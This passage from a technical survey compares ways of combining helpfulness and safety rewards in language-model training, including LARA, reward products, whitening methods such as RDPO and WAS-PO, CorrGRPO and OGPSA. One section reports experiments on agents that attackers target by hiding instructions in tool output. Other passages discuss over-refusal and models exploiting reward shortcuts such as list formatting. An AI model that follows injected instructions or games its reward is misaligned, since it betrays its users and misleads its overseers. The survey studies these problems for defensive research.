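The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and it covers the cost model's average score, not actual harm. The researchers trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used, so a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful. With a residual cost, the test would still be statistically valid, but it would show only that the model is no more harmful than its helpfulness predicts.

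### A cap without retraining

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), a method from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, caps the average cost while the model generates responses and leaves the model unchanged. A developer samples responses to a small set of prompts and searches for the λ at which the average cost meets the cap. Since raising λ never raises the average cost, a binary search finds the value quickly. The system then scores new responses by h − λ·c, for example in best-of-N sampling.

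For Llama 3.2-3B, the calibrated λ was 0.6. Smaller values led to results that exceeded the cap, while a value of 2 reduced helpfulness and improved harmlessness only a little. Best-of-N with the calibrated λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that left the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

In LARA, the effect of residualizing depends on where the residual is used. If the search uses it to check the cap, the limit on harm loosens as it does in training. If the residual is used only in the score that ranks responses, and the original cost still decides whether the cap is met, the search can usually undo the change by choosing a different λ. With a slope of 0.6, for example, a λ of about 0.94 on the residual cost ranks responses exactly as a λ of 0.6 does on the original cost.

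Scores from the dedicated reward and cost models showed a benefit from calibrating λ, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings showed hardly any, and under best-of-N they barely changed with λ. Across all methods and values of λ, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT tends to merge the two qualities into one. That is plausible, but a correlation can't show which judge is right, only that the effect of residualizing depends heavily on the judge.

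### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI used a product in its safe-completion training for GPT-5:

r = h·s, with h and s both between 0 and 1.

A serious violation of the safety policy gets s = 0 and therefore no reward, full compliance gets s = 1, and minor violations get a value in between. As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains, the helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear refusal that suggests a safe alternative. The model can therefore earn a good reward even when it can't safely do what the user asked.

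The table shows what happens if a developer replaces s with s − b·h in this formula. The scores and slopes are invented.

| Response | h | s | Original product | Product with b = 0.5 | Product with b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but harmful answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
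| Complete and safe answer | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

With a negative slope, the harmful answer's reward is almost five times that of the bare refusal, so the product no longer rules it out. With a positive slope, the harmful answer gets a safety value of −0.5, which is meaningless as a degree of safety. The new product is h·s − b·h², so extra helpfulness can lower the reward of a perfectly safe answer. With a slope of 0.8, that reward starts to fall at a helpfulness of about 0.63.

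Subtracting the intercept as well makes some residuals negative even when every response is safe. Suppose the reward is helpfulness multiplied by the residual, and the regression line predicts a safety score of 0.98 for an answer with a helpfulness of 1 that scores 0.97. Its residual and reward are both −0.01. A nearly useless reply with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a residual of 0.01 earns a higher reward of 0.001. If the developer also centers the helpfulness scores on zero, a response that is unhelpful and unusually harmful can earn a positive reward, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

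Even without residualizing, shifting the scores in a product can remove the veto. Zhang and colleagues use

(safety + E) × (helpfulness + 0.5),

where both scores run from 0 to 1 and E is the average safety of responses to the prompt. They add the constants so that a zero on one score can't cancel the other. But if E is 0.8, the most helpful harmful response gets 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, while a safe but useless one gets 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. This is the reverse of the ranking they wanted.

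### How well products work

OpenAI compared a model given safe-completion training with an otherwise matched model trained either to comply fully or to refuse. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when the intent was clearly benign or malicious. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, its answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. In a separate test on illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

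On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 Thinking with its older model o3. When the models gave unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, so the matched pair is better evidence.

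Even the matched pair doesn't isolate the effect of the product, because the safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, which showed it how to give partial help or redirect the user. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong et al., 2026) makes a more direct comparison by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on either the sum or the product of helpfulness and safety rewards. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.01 on every measure across three test sets. However, the training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of mostly ordinary instructions, which probably led to few responses harmful enough for the choice between sum and product to matter.

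### A sum that requires both

Addition can also behave like a requirement that a response be both helpful and safe. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, first pick a reference response for each goal. For harmlessness, this can be a stock refusal. They then transform each reward before adding:

u = log σ(h − h_ref) + log σ(s − s_ref).

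Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(h − h_ref) is the probability that a judge finds the response more helpful than the reference. The sum of the logarithms of two probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so u measures how likely the response is to beat both references.

In one example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both goals, while another has a 45% chance on one goal and a 99% chance on the other. Adding the original rewards gives the two responses equal totals. After the transformation, the balanced response has a product of 0.81 and the lopsided one 0.45, so the same amount of training favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

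The transformation also gives more weight to whichever score is lower relative to its reference. If a response's helpfulness is 3 points above its reference and its safety is 2 points below, a small gain in safety adds about 19 times as much to u as an equal gain in helpfulness. With a fixed weight, a point of safety counts the same for every response.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given prompt and response, the judgment of helpfulness doesn't depend on the judgment of harmlessness. This is a much weaker assumption than zero correlation between the scores, because helpful responses can still tend to be safer, or less safe, than others. Wang and colleagues say they don't need the two qualities to be independent across responses, so their method gives no reason to decorrelate the rewards first.

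Residualizing would break the link between safety scores and probability. Suppose a response's safety score is 2 points below the stock refusal's, so a judge would find the response more harmless only 12% of the time. Suppose also that its helpfulness score is 4 points higher and the slope is −0.5. Residualizing both safety scores removes the 2-point gap, so the formula gives the response a 50% chance of beating the refusal on harmlessness.

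Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's data and counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed rewards won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, both in best-of-N sampling and in reinforcement learning. This test favors their method, because the transformation is designed for the goal being measured. Models trained on a single transformed reward also relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional, which is more independent evidence of improvement.

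### Over-refusal

Strict safety rules can make a model refuse too often. Under Llama 2's rule, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on tagged prompts, so a curt refusal can score as high as a useful answer even if the question was harmless.

Rules based on the prompt can also be too lenient. OpenAI gave o3, which had been trained to either comply or refuse, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the blunter one.

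When the slope is negative, residualizing favors helpful responses, which could counter over-refusal. But the adjustment depends only on helpfulness, so a harmful response gets the same boost as an equally helpful safe one. Giving credit for safe alternatives, as OpenAI does, raises the reward for a useful refusal without raising it for a harmful answer. Safe RLHF instead lowers λ once the model meets the cap on average harm, which reduces the pressure to refuse while keeping the cap in place.

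### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues argue that combining rewards before training makes conflicting goals compete within each update. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate version of the model for each reward, plus a negative version that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. The versions share one underlying language model and differ in a short learned prefix. To choose each next token, the system combines their logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible tokens:

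combined logits = α_h·(helpfulness version) + α_s·(safety version) − γ·(negative version),

where α_h + α_s − γ = 1. The developer can change these weights after training.

On Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM scored higher than GRPO and GDPO on both usefulness and harmlessness in all three test sets. These are the averages of the two scores:

| Method | Alpaca | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum of rewards | 3.26 | 3.53 | 5.57 |
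| GRPO, product of rewards | 3.25 | 3.53 | 5.57 |
| GDPO | 3.20 | 3.53 | 5.56 |
| PRISM | 3.41 | 3.65 | 5.61 |

PRISM's gains are consistent but small, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it is 0.04 ahead. It also needs more computation because the system must run all three versions for every token.

In theory, mixing policies still adds rewards. Liang and colleagues derive their mixture from an objective that adds α_h·h and α_s·s and subtracts a penalty for responses that do badly on any reward. If the safety version trained on a residual, the weight on helpfulness in that objective would become α_h − α_s·b, as in an ordinary weighted sum. If the slope b were negative, the negative version would also be less likely to learn that a helpful but harmful response is a failure.

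A developer could try to correct the first problem by changing α_h and α_s after training, but correcting the second would require retraining the negative version. Liang and colleagues tested changing the weights only on tool use, where raising a reward's weight improved the corresponding measure. They did not test whether a developer can make a model safer by changing the weights.

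## Decorrelating rewards during reinforcement learning

PRISM keeps the rewards separate until the model generates text, but most developers still train on one combined score. In 2026, three research groups published methods that adjust this score for correlation between rewards while the model trains. Two whiten the rewards, and the other changes only the size of the training update. None residualizes one reward against another. Their experiments mostly used rewards for correctness, format and length. The closest to a safety reward was one for resisting attacks on software agents.

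### How whitening works

Residualizing changes only the safety reward, while whitening changes both rewards by the same rule. If the helpfulness score h and the safety score s have unit variance and correlation ρ, their sum h + s and difference h − s are uncorrelated. Whitening divides the sum by √(1 + ρ) and the difference by √(1 − ρ) to give them equal variance, then converts them back into a helpfulness component and a safety component. In matrix notation, the components are Σ^(−1/2) times the original scores, where Σ is the correlation matrix.

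At a correlation of −0.5, few responses do well on both scores, so the sum varies little and the difference varies a lot. Whitening multiplies the sum by 1.41 and the difference by 0.82, which gives

helpfulness component = 1.12·h + 0.30·s

safety component = 0.30·h + 1.12·s.

The components are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.97 with the score it came from. As Olaleye and colleagues note, no other whitening method gives a higher total for these correlations. Residualizing leaves h unchanged, but the residual's correlation with s is only 0.87.

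Suppose the developer gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.5. Multiplying out the components gives effective weights of 1.26 on h and 0.86 on s, so whitening raises the ratio of safety to helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.68. Residualizing lowers it to 0.40. The two methods shift the balance in opposite directions at other correlations too:

| Correlation | Plain sum | Safety residualized | Whitened |
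|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.91 | −0.18 |

Each number is the effective weight on safety divided by the effective weight on helpfulness. The negative number in the last row means that, of two equally helpful responses, the less safe one gets the higher total.

Whitening shifts the balance between the rewards in a direction that depends on which one has the larger weight. If safety has a weight of 1 and helpfulness 0.5, whitening at a correlation of −0.5 lowers the safety-to-helpfulness ratio from 2 to 1.48. Whitening brings the two weights closer together when the correlation is negative and pushes them apart when it is positive.

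### Equal weights

With equal weights, whitening two standardized rewards has no effect on their ranking. The differences cancel when the components are added, which leaves

helpfulness component + safety component = (h + s) / √(1 + ρ).

At a correlation of −0.5, this multiplies every total by 1.41. GRPO and GDPO both normalize their totals, which removes this factor if it is the same for the whole batch.

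A third reward changes this. Suppose two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a third is unrelated to both, and all three have a weight of 1. Whitening lowers the effective weight of each correlated reward to 0.75 and leaves the unrelated one at 1. Here whitening does what its supporters want, provided that the correlated rewards really are redundant.

### Whitening in LongCat-Flash

Bai, Liu and colleagues call their method for LongCat-Flash Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO). A single training run covered four kinds of task, each with its own rewards:

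| Task | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct answer, length |
| Code | Working program, length |
| Instruction following | Explicit constraints met, rubric score |
| General writing | Rubric score, reward model, length |

RDPO first limits the secondary rewards when a response fails at its main task. For example, if a piece of writing scores below 0.5 on its rubric (a list of requirements), RDPO caps its reward-model score at the rubric score, so good style can't make up for ignoring the request. Most length rewards have a similar limit.

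RDPO's next step is quantile normalization. With GDPO's standardized scores, one unusual response can dominate the update. If one of eight responses passes a test, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35, so the passing response has as much influence as the other seven combined. RDPO instead sorts the responses by score and measures the gaps between neighboring scores. It compresses large gaps with a logarithm, then uses the compressed gaps to space the responses along a normal distribution.

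After five warm-up steps, RDPO also whitens the rewards that each task uses, using a running estimate of how they vary together. It then adds the whitened rewards with equal weights and normalizes the totals over the batch.

The limits on secondary rewards create some of the correlation that whitening then removes. A length reward that drops whenever the answer is wrong will correlate with correctness. Similarly, if a developer limited the helpfulness reward on unsafe responses, helpfulness and safety scores would become more positively correlated for a reason the developer intended.

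Bai, Liu and colleagues tested quantile normalization and whitening separately on a smaller model from the same family, with GDPO as the baseline.

| Training | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Hard prompts (ArenaHard) | Creative writing (ArenaHard) | Code (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 59.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 82.9 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 83.5 |
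| Quantile normalization only | 81.7 | 59.7 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 85.4 |
| Whitening only | 81.3 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 84.1 |
| Both | 83.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 21.5 | 85.4 |

Whitening alone raised the IFEval score by 2.8 points, but removing repeated information can't explain the gain. The instruction-following task used only two rewards with equal weights, so removing the information they share would only rescale their total.

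A more likely explanation is that whitening also equalizes the rewards' variances. GDPO gives a reward no influence on a prompt where every response gets the same score, which probably happens often with a pass-or-fail check of constraints. If it happened on half the prompts, that reward would have half the variance of the rubric score over the batch. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, whitening would give the constraint reward about 1.7 times the weight of the rubric score. This would train the model more strongly to meet explicit constraints, which IFEval measures.

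Whitening can also change the balance between tasks, because it rescales each task's totals by a different factor. Part of the gain could also be chance, since the results include no measure of how much scores vary between repeated runs.

The creative-writing results are harder to reconcile with the researchers' view that the two steps complement each other. Each step alone improved on GDPO, but together they lowered the score from 24.0 to 21.5. All the trained versions scored below the untrained model's 30.1.

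On the full-size LongCat-Flash, the creative writing score rose from 70.6 before reinforcement learning to 82.5 with GRPO and 89.0 with RDPO. On hard prompts, RDPO scored 76.1 and GRPO 65.8. RDPO beat GRPO on 12 of 14 benchmarks, though on three of them it remained slightly below the model's score before reinforcement learning.

These results support RDPO as a whole, but they don't show that whitening helped. Bai, Liu and colleagues did not report a full-size run with GDPO or with whitening alone, so the gains over GRPO could come from normalizing each reward separately. No reward in either experiment measured safety.

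### An efficiency measure that penalizes trade-offs

Bai, Liu and colleagues also use a measure they call effective information efficiency to judge how well a method combines rewards. It multiplies two factors, one of which is the 1 / (1 + |ρ|) discussed earlier. This factor uses the absolute value of the correlation, so it treats a trade-off between two rewards as redundancy, even though neither reward repeats the other.

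The other factor measures how close the effective weights are to equal. It is 1 when they are equal and 0.8 when one reward has three times the weight of the other. A developer who deliberately weighted safety three times as heavily as helpfulness would therefore get a lower efficiency score.

RDPO scored higher than GDPO on this measure throughout training. One would expect this of a method that removes correlations, whether or not it produces a better model.

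### How whitening can reverse a reward

Whitening matters more when the weights differ, as they do in Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (WAS-PO), the method proposed by Olaleye and colleagues. They describe the plain sum as a sum of the whitened components with weights Σ^(1/2)w, where w contains the weights the developer chose. At a correlation of −0.5, chosen weights of 1 and 0.5 become 0.84 on the helpfulness component and 0.22 on the safety component. WAS-PO restores them to 1 and 0.5, which is a correction only if the developer meant the weights to apply to the whitened components.

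The drawback is that whitening can give a reward a negative weight. Let the heavier reward have weight a and the lighter one weight b. After whitening, the effective weight on the lighter reward is

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ)).

When two scores are almost identical, their difference has very little variance, so whitening magnifies it. The magnified difference counts in favor of the heavier reward and against the lighter one. The lighter reward's effective weight turns negative when

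ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

The threshold is 0.8 with weights of 1 and 0.5, 0.55 with weights of 1 and 0.3, and about 0.2 with weights of 1 and 0.1. A developer who adds safety with a small weight could therefore end up training against it even when the correlation is modest. This does not happen if the weights are equal or the correlation is negative.

By contrast, residualizing the safety reward can turn the weight on helpfulness negative, but never the weight on safety.

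### A reward that training drove down

Olaleye and colleagues saw a reversal when they trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They gave the reward for correct answers a weight of 1 and the reward for using a required answer format a weight of 0.3, and they counted the format reward only if the answer was correct.

Early in training, nearly every correct answer also had the right format, so the correlation between the accuracy and format rewards was about 0.98. At that correlation, whitening changes the weights to 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, so a correct answer without the right format earns more than one with it. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards reached 0.86.

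The running estimate of the correlation made this worse. By step 50 the correlation among new responses had fallen to about 0.41, below the threshold of 0.55, but each new batch counted for only 1% of the estimate. The estimate started at 0.98, so it could not fall below the threshold before step 58 unless the new correlations were negative.

High correlation did not always cause a collapse. In other runs, the estimated correlation between the format and length rewards reached 1.000, and whitening gave length a negative weight. But the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among the responses that earned one, so the model had little to gain by lowering it. In the mathematics run, the model could drop the format without losing accuracy because the grader accepted the last number in the response.

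A safety reward could be vulnerable for the same reason, since a response to a harmful request can become more dangerous without becoming less helpful. Olaleye and colleagues ran no experiments with safety rewards, but they advise against whitening one unless its effective weight cannot go below zero. They suggest, but did not test, replacing negative weights with zero or turning off whitening if a reward with a negative weight keeps falling.

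WAS-PO also risks using the wrong correlation for some prompts, because it estimates a single correlation from every response in a batch. Benign prompts could bring the estimate to 0.5 even if the correlation on risky prompts were −0.5. With a task weight of 1 and a safety weight of 0.5, whitening would then cut safety's relative weight on the risky prompts from 0.5 to 0.27, whereas using the correlation from those prompts alone would raise it to 0.68.

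### Higher training reward, but no better on new tasks

In their main experiments, Olaleye and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model to call software tools. The rewards were for accuracy (weight 1), format (0.5), length (0.3) and structure (0.2). The secondary rewards were zero if the accuracy reward was zero, which was the main reason the rewards were correlated. The table gives the average weighted reward during training and the final accuracy on 500 new prompts.

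| Rewards used | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | New prompts, GRPO | New prompts, GDPO | New prompts, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| The same, plus length | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| The same, plus structure | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three rewards, WAS-PO's training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, and it was higher in all seven repetitions. With four rewards, it was 3.9% higher, based on three repetitions. On new prompts, WAS-PO was slightly less accurate than GDPO with three rewards, but the difference could easily be chance. With four rewards, its accuracy was 0.03 lower, although only two repetitions had scores on new prompts.

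The training gain may not come from whitening, because WAS-PO also changes how rewards are standardized. GDPO standardizes each reward within a prompt's group of responses, while WAS-PO does so over the whole batch. Olaleye and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes only in the experiment with accuracy and format rewards. On the same three repetitions, GDPO averaged 0.986, WAS-PO 0.972, and WAS-PO without whitening 0.965. Standardizing over the batch therefore seems to explain WAS-PO's lower score in that experiment, and whitening may have helped slightly. But the average was only 0.007 higher with whitening, and rerunning the same configuration changed the result by about 0.006.

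They offer three explanations for why the training reward was higher with more rewards. Whitening gave accuracy more weight relative to format, and every other reward depended on accuracy. GDPO may also have wasted training on tiny differences in length, which it scales up to full size on each prompt. Finally, batch normalization gives the model feedback even when all four responses to a prompt score the same, while GDPO gives none. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

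The correlations are also hard to estimate. With three rewards and 32 responses per batch, the researchers' upper limit on the squared estimation error at step 100 was 7.3, while the squared size of the whitening correction was only 0.25. The limit is loose, so the actual error may be much smaller, but it could still be as large as the correction. The problem gets worse as rewards become more alike, which is also when whitening changes the weights most.

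### Correlation in the denominator

*CorrGRPO* leaves the weighted sum alone and changes only the number that divides it. For two rewards, the advantage of response i is

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / √(2 + 2ρ),

where r is the combined reward and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards among the responses to that prompt. Every response to a prompt has the same denominator, so the relative weights and the ranking stay the same. The method can't reverse a reward or shift the balance from safety to helpfulness within a prompt.

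CorrGRPO also can't fix a badly chosen scale. In the rice example, dividing the safety scores by ten made GRPO rank the refusal below the dangerous answer. CorrGRPO would do the same because it starts from the same total.

Despite CorrGRPO's name, GRPO also corrects for correlation between rewards, because it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is larger when the rewards rise and fall together. Unlike CorrGRPO's denominator, GRPO's also depends on how widely each reward varies. If both rewards have a standard deviation of σ on a prompt, CorrGRPO's advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by σ, whatever the correlation.

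Comparisons between the two methods therefore largely test how much weight each prompt should get. With pass-or-fail rewards, σ is 0.53 if four of eight responses pass and 0.35 if only one does. CorrGRPO gives more weight than GRPO does to prompts on which the responses are evenly split.

The coding experiments fit this explanation. For a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters, CorrGRPO raised the average score on four benchmarks from 47.3 under GRPO to 51.5. Adding the new denominator to GDPO instead lowered the average from 48.9 to 48.2. GDPO divides the whole batch by the same final denominator, so changing it can't alter the balance between prompts.

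### Agents under attack

Of the three methods, *CorrGRPO* comes closest to training on a safety reward, in its experiments on agents, which are language models that use software tools to complete tasks. In a prompt-injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output, hoping that the agent will follow them. The experiments used two equally weighted rewards, one that was 1 if the agent completed the user's task and another that was 1 if the attacker's goal failed.

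These rewards can conflict, because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. However, the results may not apply to the scores of a safety reward model, because resisting hidden instructions is a narrower goal than avoiding harm, and a program checked the outcomes for both rewards.

The researchers trained three models in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks, and tested them there and on Agent Security Bench, which they did not use for training. The table shows joint accuracy, which gives credit for completing a task with and without an attack, but only if the attack fails.

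| Model | AgentDojo: untrained | AgentDojo: GRPO | AgentDojo: CorrGRPO | Security Bench: untrained | Security Bench: GRPO | Security Bench: CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.0 | 60.1 | 89.6 | 6.1 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 42.0 | 31.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 49.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |

The rise from 31.4% to 47.9% for the 7B model on Agent Security Bench looks large partly because GRPO had made the model worse. Without attacks, the untrained model completed 64.8% of tasks, the GRPO model 30.0% and the CorrGRPO model 59.8%. CorrGRPO's joint accuracy was 5.9 points higher than the untrained model's.

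GRPO did better than CorrGRPO on some AgentDojo measures. It had slightly higher joint accuracy for the 8B model, and fewer attacks succeeded against it for the 3B model (0% versus 1.5%) and the 7B model (0.3% versus 1.3%). For the 3B and 7B models, CorrGRPO was slightly less secure but completed more tasks under attack. On InjecAgent, another attack benchmark, CorrGRPO had a lower overall rate of successful attacks than GRPO for all three models. The largest drop was from 13.5% to 6.2%, for the 7B model.

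The AgentDojo scores for tasks without attacks are based on only 21 tasks. The 3B model's score was 52% with GRPO and 95% with CorrGRPO, a difference of nine tasks.

### Removing overlap from the gradient

A related method has been tried on real safety data, but it adjusts the gradient instead of the reward. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), which aims to make models safer without making them worse at other things. OGPSA computes the gradient of the safety objective and the gradients for small sets of general tasks, then subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general-task gradients.

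With a single set of general tasks, the safety gradient g_s and the general gradient g_h give the update direction

g_s − ( g_s·g_h / g_h·g_h )·g_h.

The formula resembles s − b·h, with dot products in place of the covariance and variance. But the regression slope b describes how scores vary together across responses, while the ratio in OGPSA describes how a small change to the model would affect both objectives. Subtracting that multiple of g_h cancels the safety update's effect on the general tasks, at least for small steps. If the update would also have made the model more helpful, that benefit is lost too.

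Sun and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table compares this training with and without OGPSA. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Qwen, standard | Qwen, OGPSA | Llama, standard | Llama, OGPSA |
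|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 95.5 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 65.8 | 63.6 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| XSTest (safety) | 92.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 51.9 | 64.0 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

OGPSA preserved much more of the models' ability to follow instructions than standard training did, but it improved safety somewhat less. The clearest difference in safety was on WildChat, where the Llama model scored 15.8 before safety training. Standard training raised this score by 43.6 points and OGPSA raised it by 30.0, so the subtraction reduced the improvement by almost a third.

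The overall average makes the trade look better than it was. It rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama, but it averages the percentage change on ten tests, so tests with very low starting scores influence it heavily. The small rise on SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained by Qwen. For Llama, it contributes 15.8 points, more than the entire gain, which means that the other nine tests together got worse. Sun and colleagues recommend reading the average alongside the individual results.

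They also found that the directions to subtract go out of date, as a regression slope can. When they trained Qwen with preference optimization alone and never updated the general-task gradients, it scored 1.5 on SimpleQA. Updating the gradients every five steps raised that score to 3.4 and improved the StrongReject score from 65.1 to 72.6.

### No direct test so far

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have residualized a safety reward against a helpfulness reward and then used the result to train a model or choose between responses. The PRISM experiments by Liang and colleagues used separate helpfulness and safety reward models, which would suit such an experiment, but they did not include whitening or residualizing.

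Experiments that vary the weights in a plain sum provide indirect evidence, because subtracting a fixed multiple of helpfulness from the safety reward is equivalent to changing those weights. In the Safe RLHF experiments, Dai and colleagues found that weighting the cost by 1 gave a better balance than weighting it by 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that cost rises by 0.5 for each extra point of helpfulness. Residualizing the cost and keeping a weight of 1 would then have the same effect as weighting the original cost by 0.67, which is closer to the setting that worked less well. Anyone with the reward models could measure the real slope and repeat the calculation.

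A direct test should therefore include a plain weighted sum of the two rewards, using the weights that residualizing produces. If the slope is fixed and the developer doesn't normalize the rewards separately, this sum and the residualized reward rank responses identically, and any difference between the trained models is due to chance or a coding mistake. An experiment could reveal something new by fitting separate slopes for benign and harmful prompts, updating the slope during training, or using GDPO to normalize the residual. Human raters or independent judges would need to score helpfulness and safety separately on both kinds of prompt, because a single average could hide that a model became more helpful by complying with harmful requests.

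## Removing response length from reward scores

Residualizing a safety reward against helpfulness remains untested, but researchers have often removed response length from reward scores. This is the best-established use of subtraction in reward modeling. Several facts about length justify it, but most of them don't hold for helpfulness and safety.

### Why reward models favor long answers

In the comparisons that developers use to train reward models, the longer answer wins slightly more than half the time, and the trained models favor longer answers even more often. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on three sets of helpfulness comparisons: WebGPT, which contains general questions; Stack, which contains technical questions; and RLCD, which contains dialogues with machine-generated preferences.

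| Dataset | How often the longer answer wins | Correlation of reward with length | Tokens per answer before training | Tokens per answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 |

Each correlation was calculated within groups of eight responses to the same prompt, then averaged across groups. On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gained in reinforcement learning came from higher scores among answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length. In comparisons judged by language models, the resulting WebGPT answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training on the real reward model.

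Unbalanced data explains only part of the bias. After the researchers balanced the RLCD data for length, the correlation was still 0.62. The reward models learned little from most comparisons, and their few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Length seems to be easy to learn when the real reasons for a preference are hard to detect.

A safety reward can instead be higher for shorter responses. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and its scores had a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3 with length. They suggest this is because short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless. But in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on both Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave longer answers higher scores.

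### Holding length constant in a regression

Language models that act as judges also favor long answers. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% of the time when told to be detailed.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

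log-odds of winning = model + length difference + difficulty of the instruction.

They then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. This narrows the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates to 41.9–51.6% and raises the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression estimates the effect of length separately for each model, by comparing that model's longer answers with its shorter ones. A good model that writes long answers therefore keeps the part of its score that reflects quality. Subtracting a simple slope of score on length would remove some of that part.

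A developer could exploit the length correction by shortening a model's answers to the questions it does badly on. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the correction would raise the model's score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues penalize large length effects, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model first.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model writes only long answers, the data can't show how it would do with short ones.

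### ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment

ArmoRM, the multi-head reward model mentioned earlier, uses a subtraction very close to residualizing. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, from eight datasets. A small network called a gating layer uses the prompt to assign each rating a nonnegative weight, and the weights sum to one.

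Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that nearly every rating shares. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted each rating r_i before weighting it:

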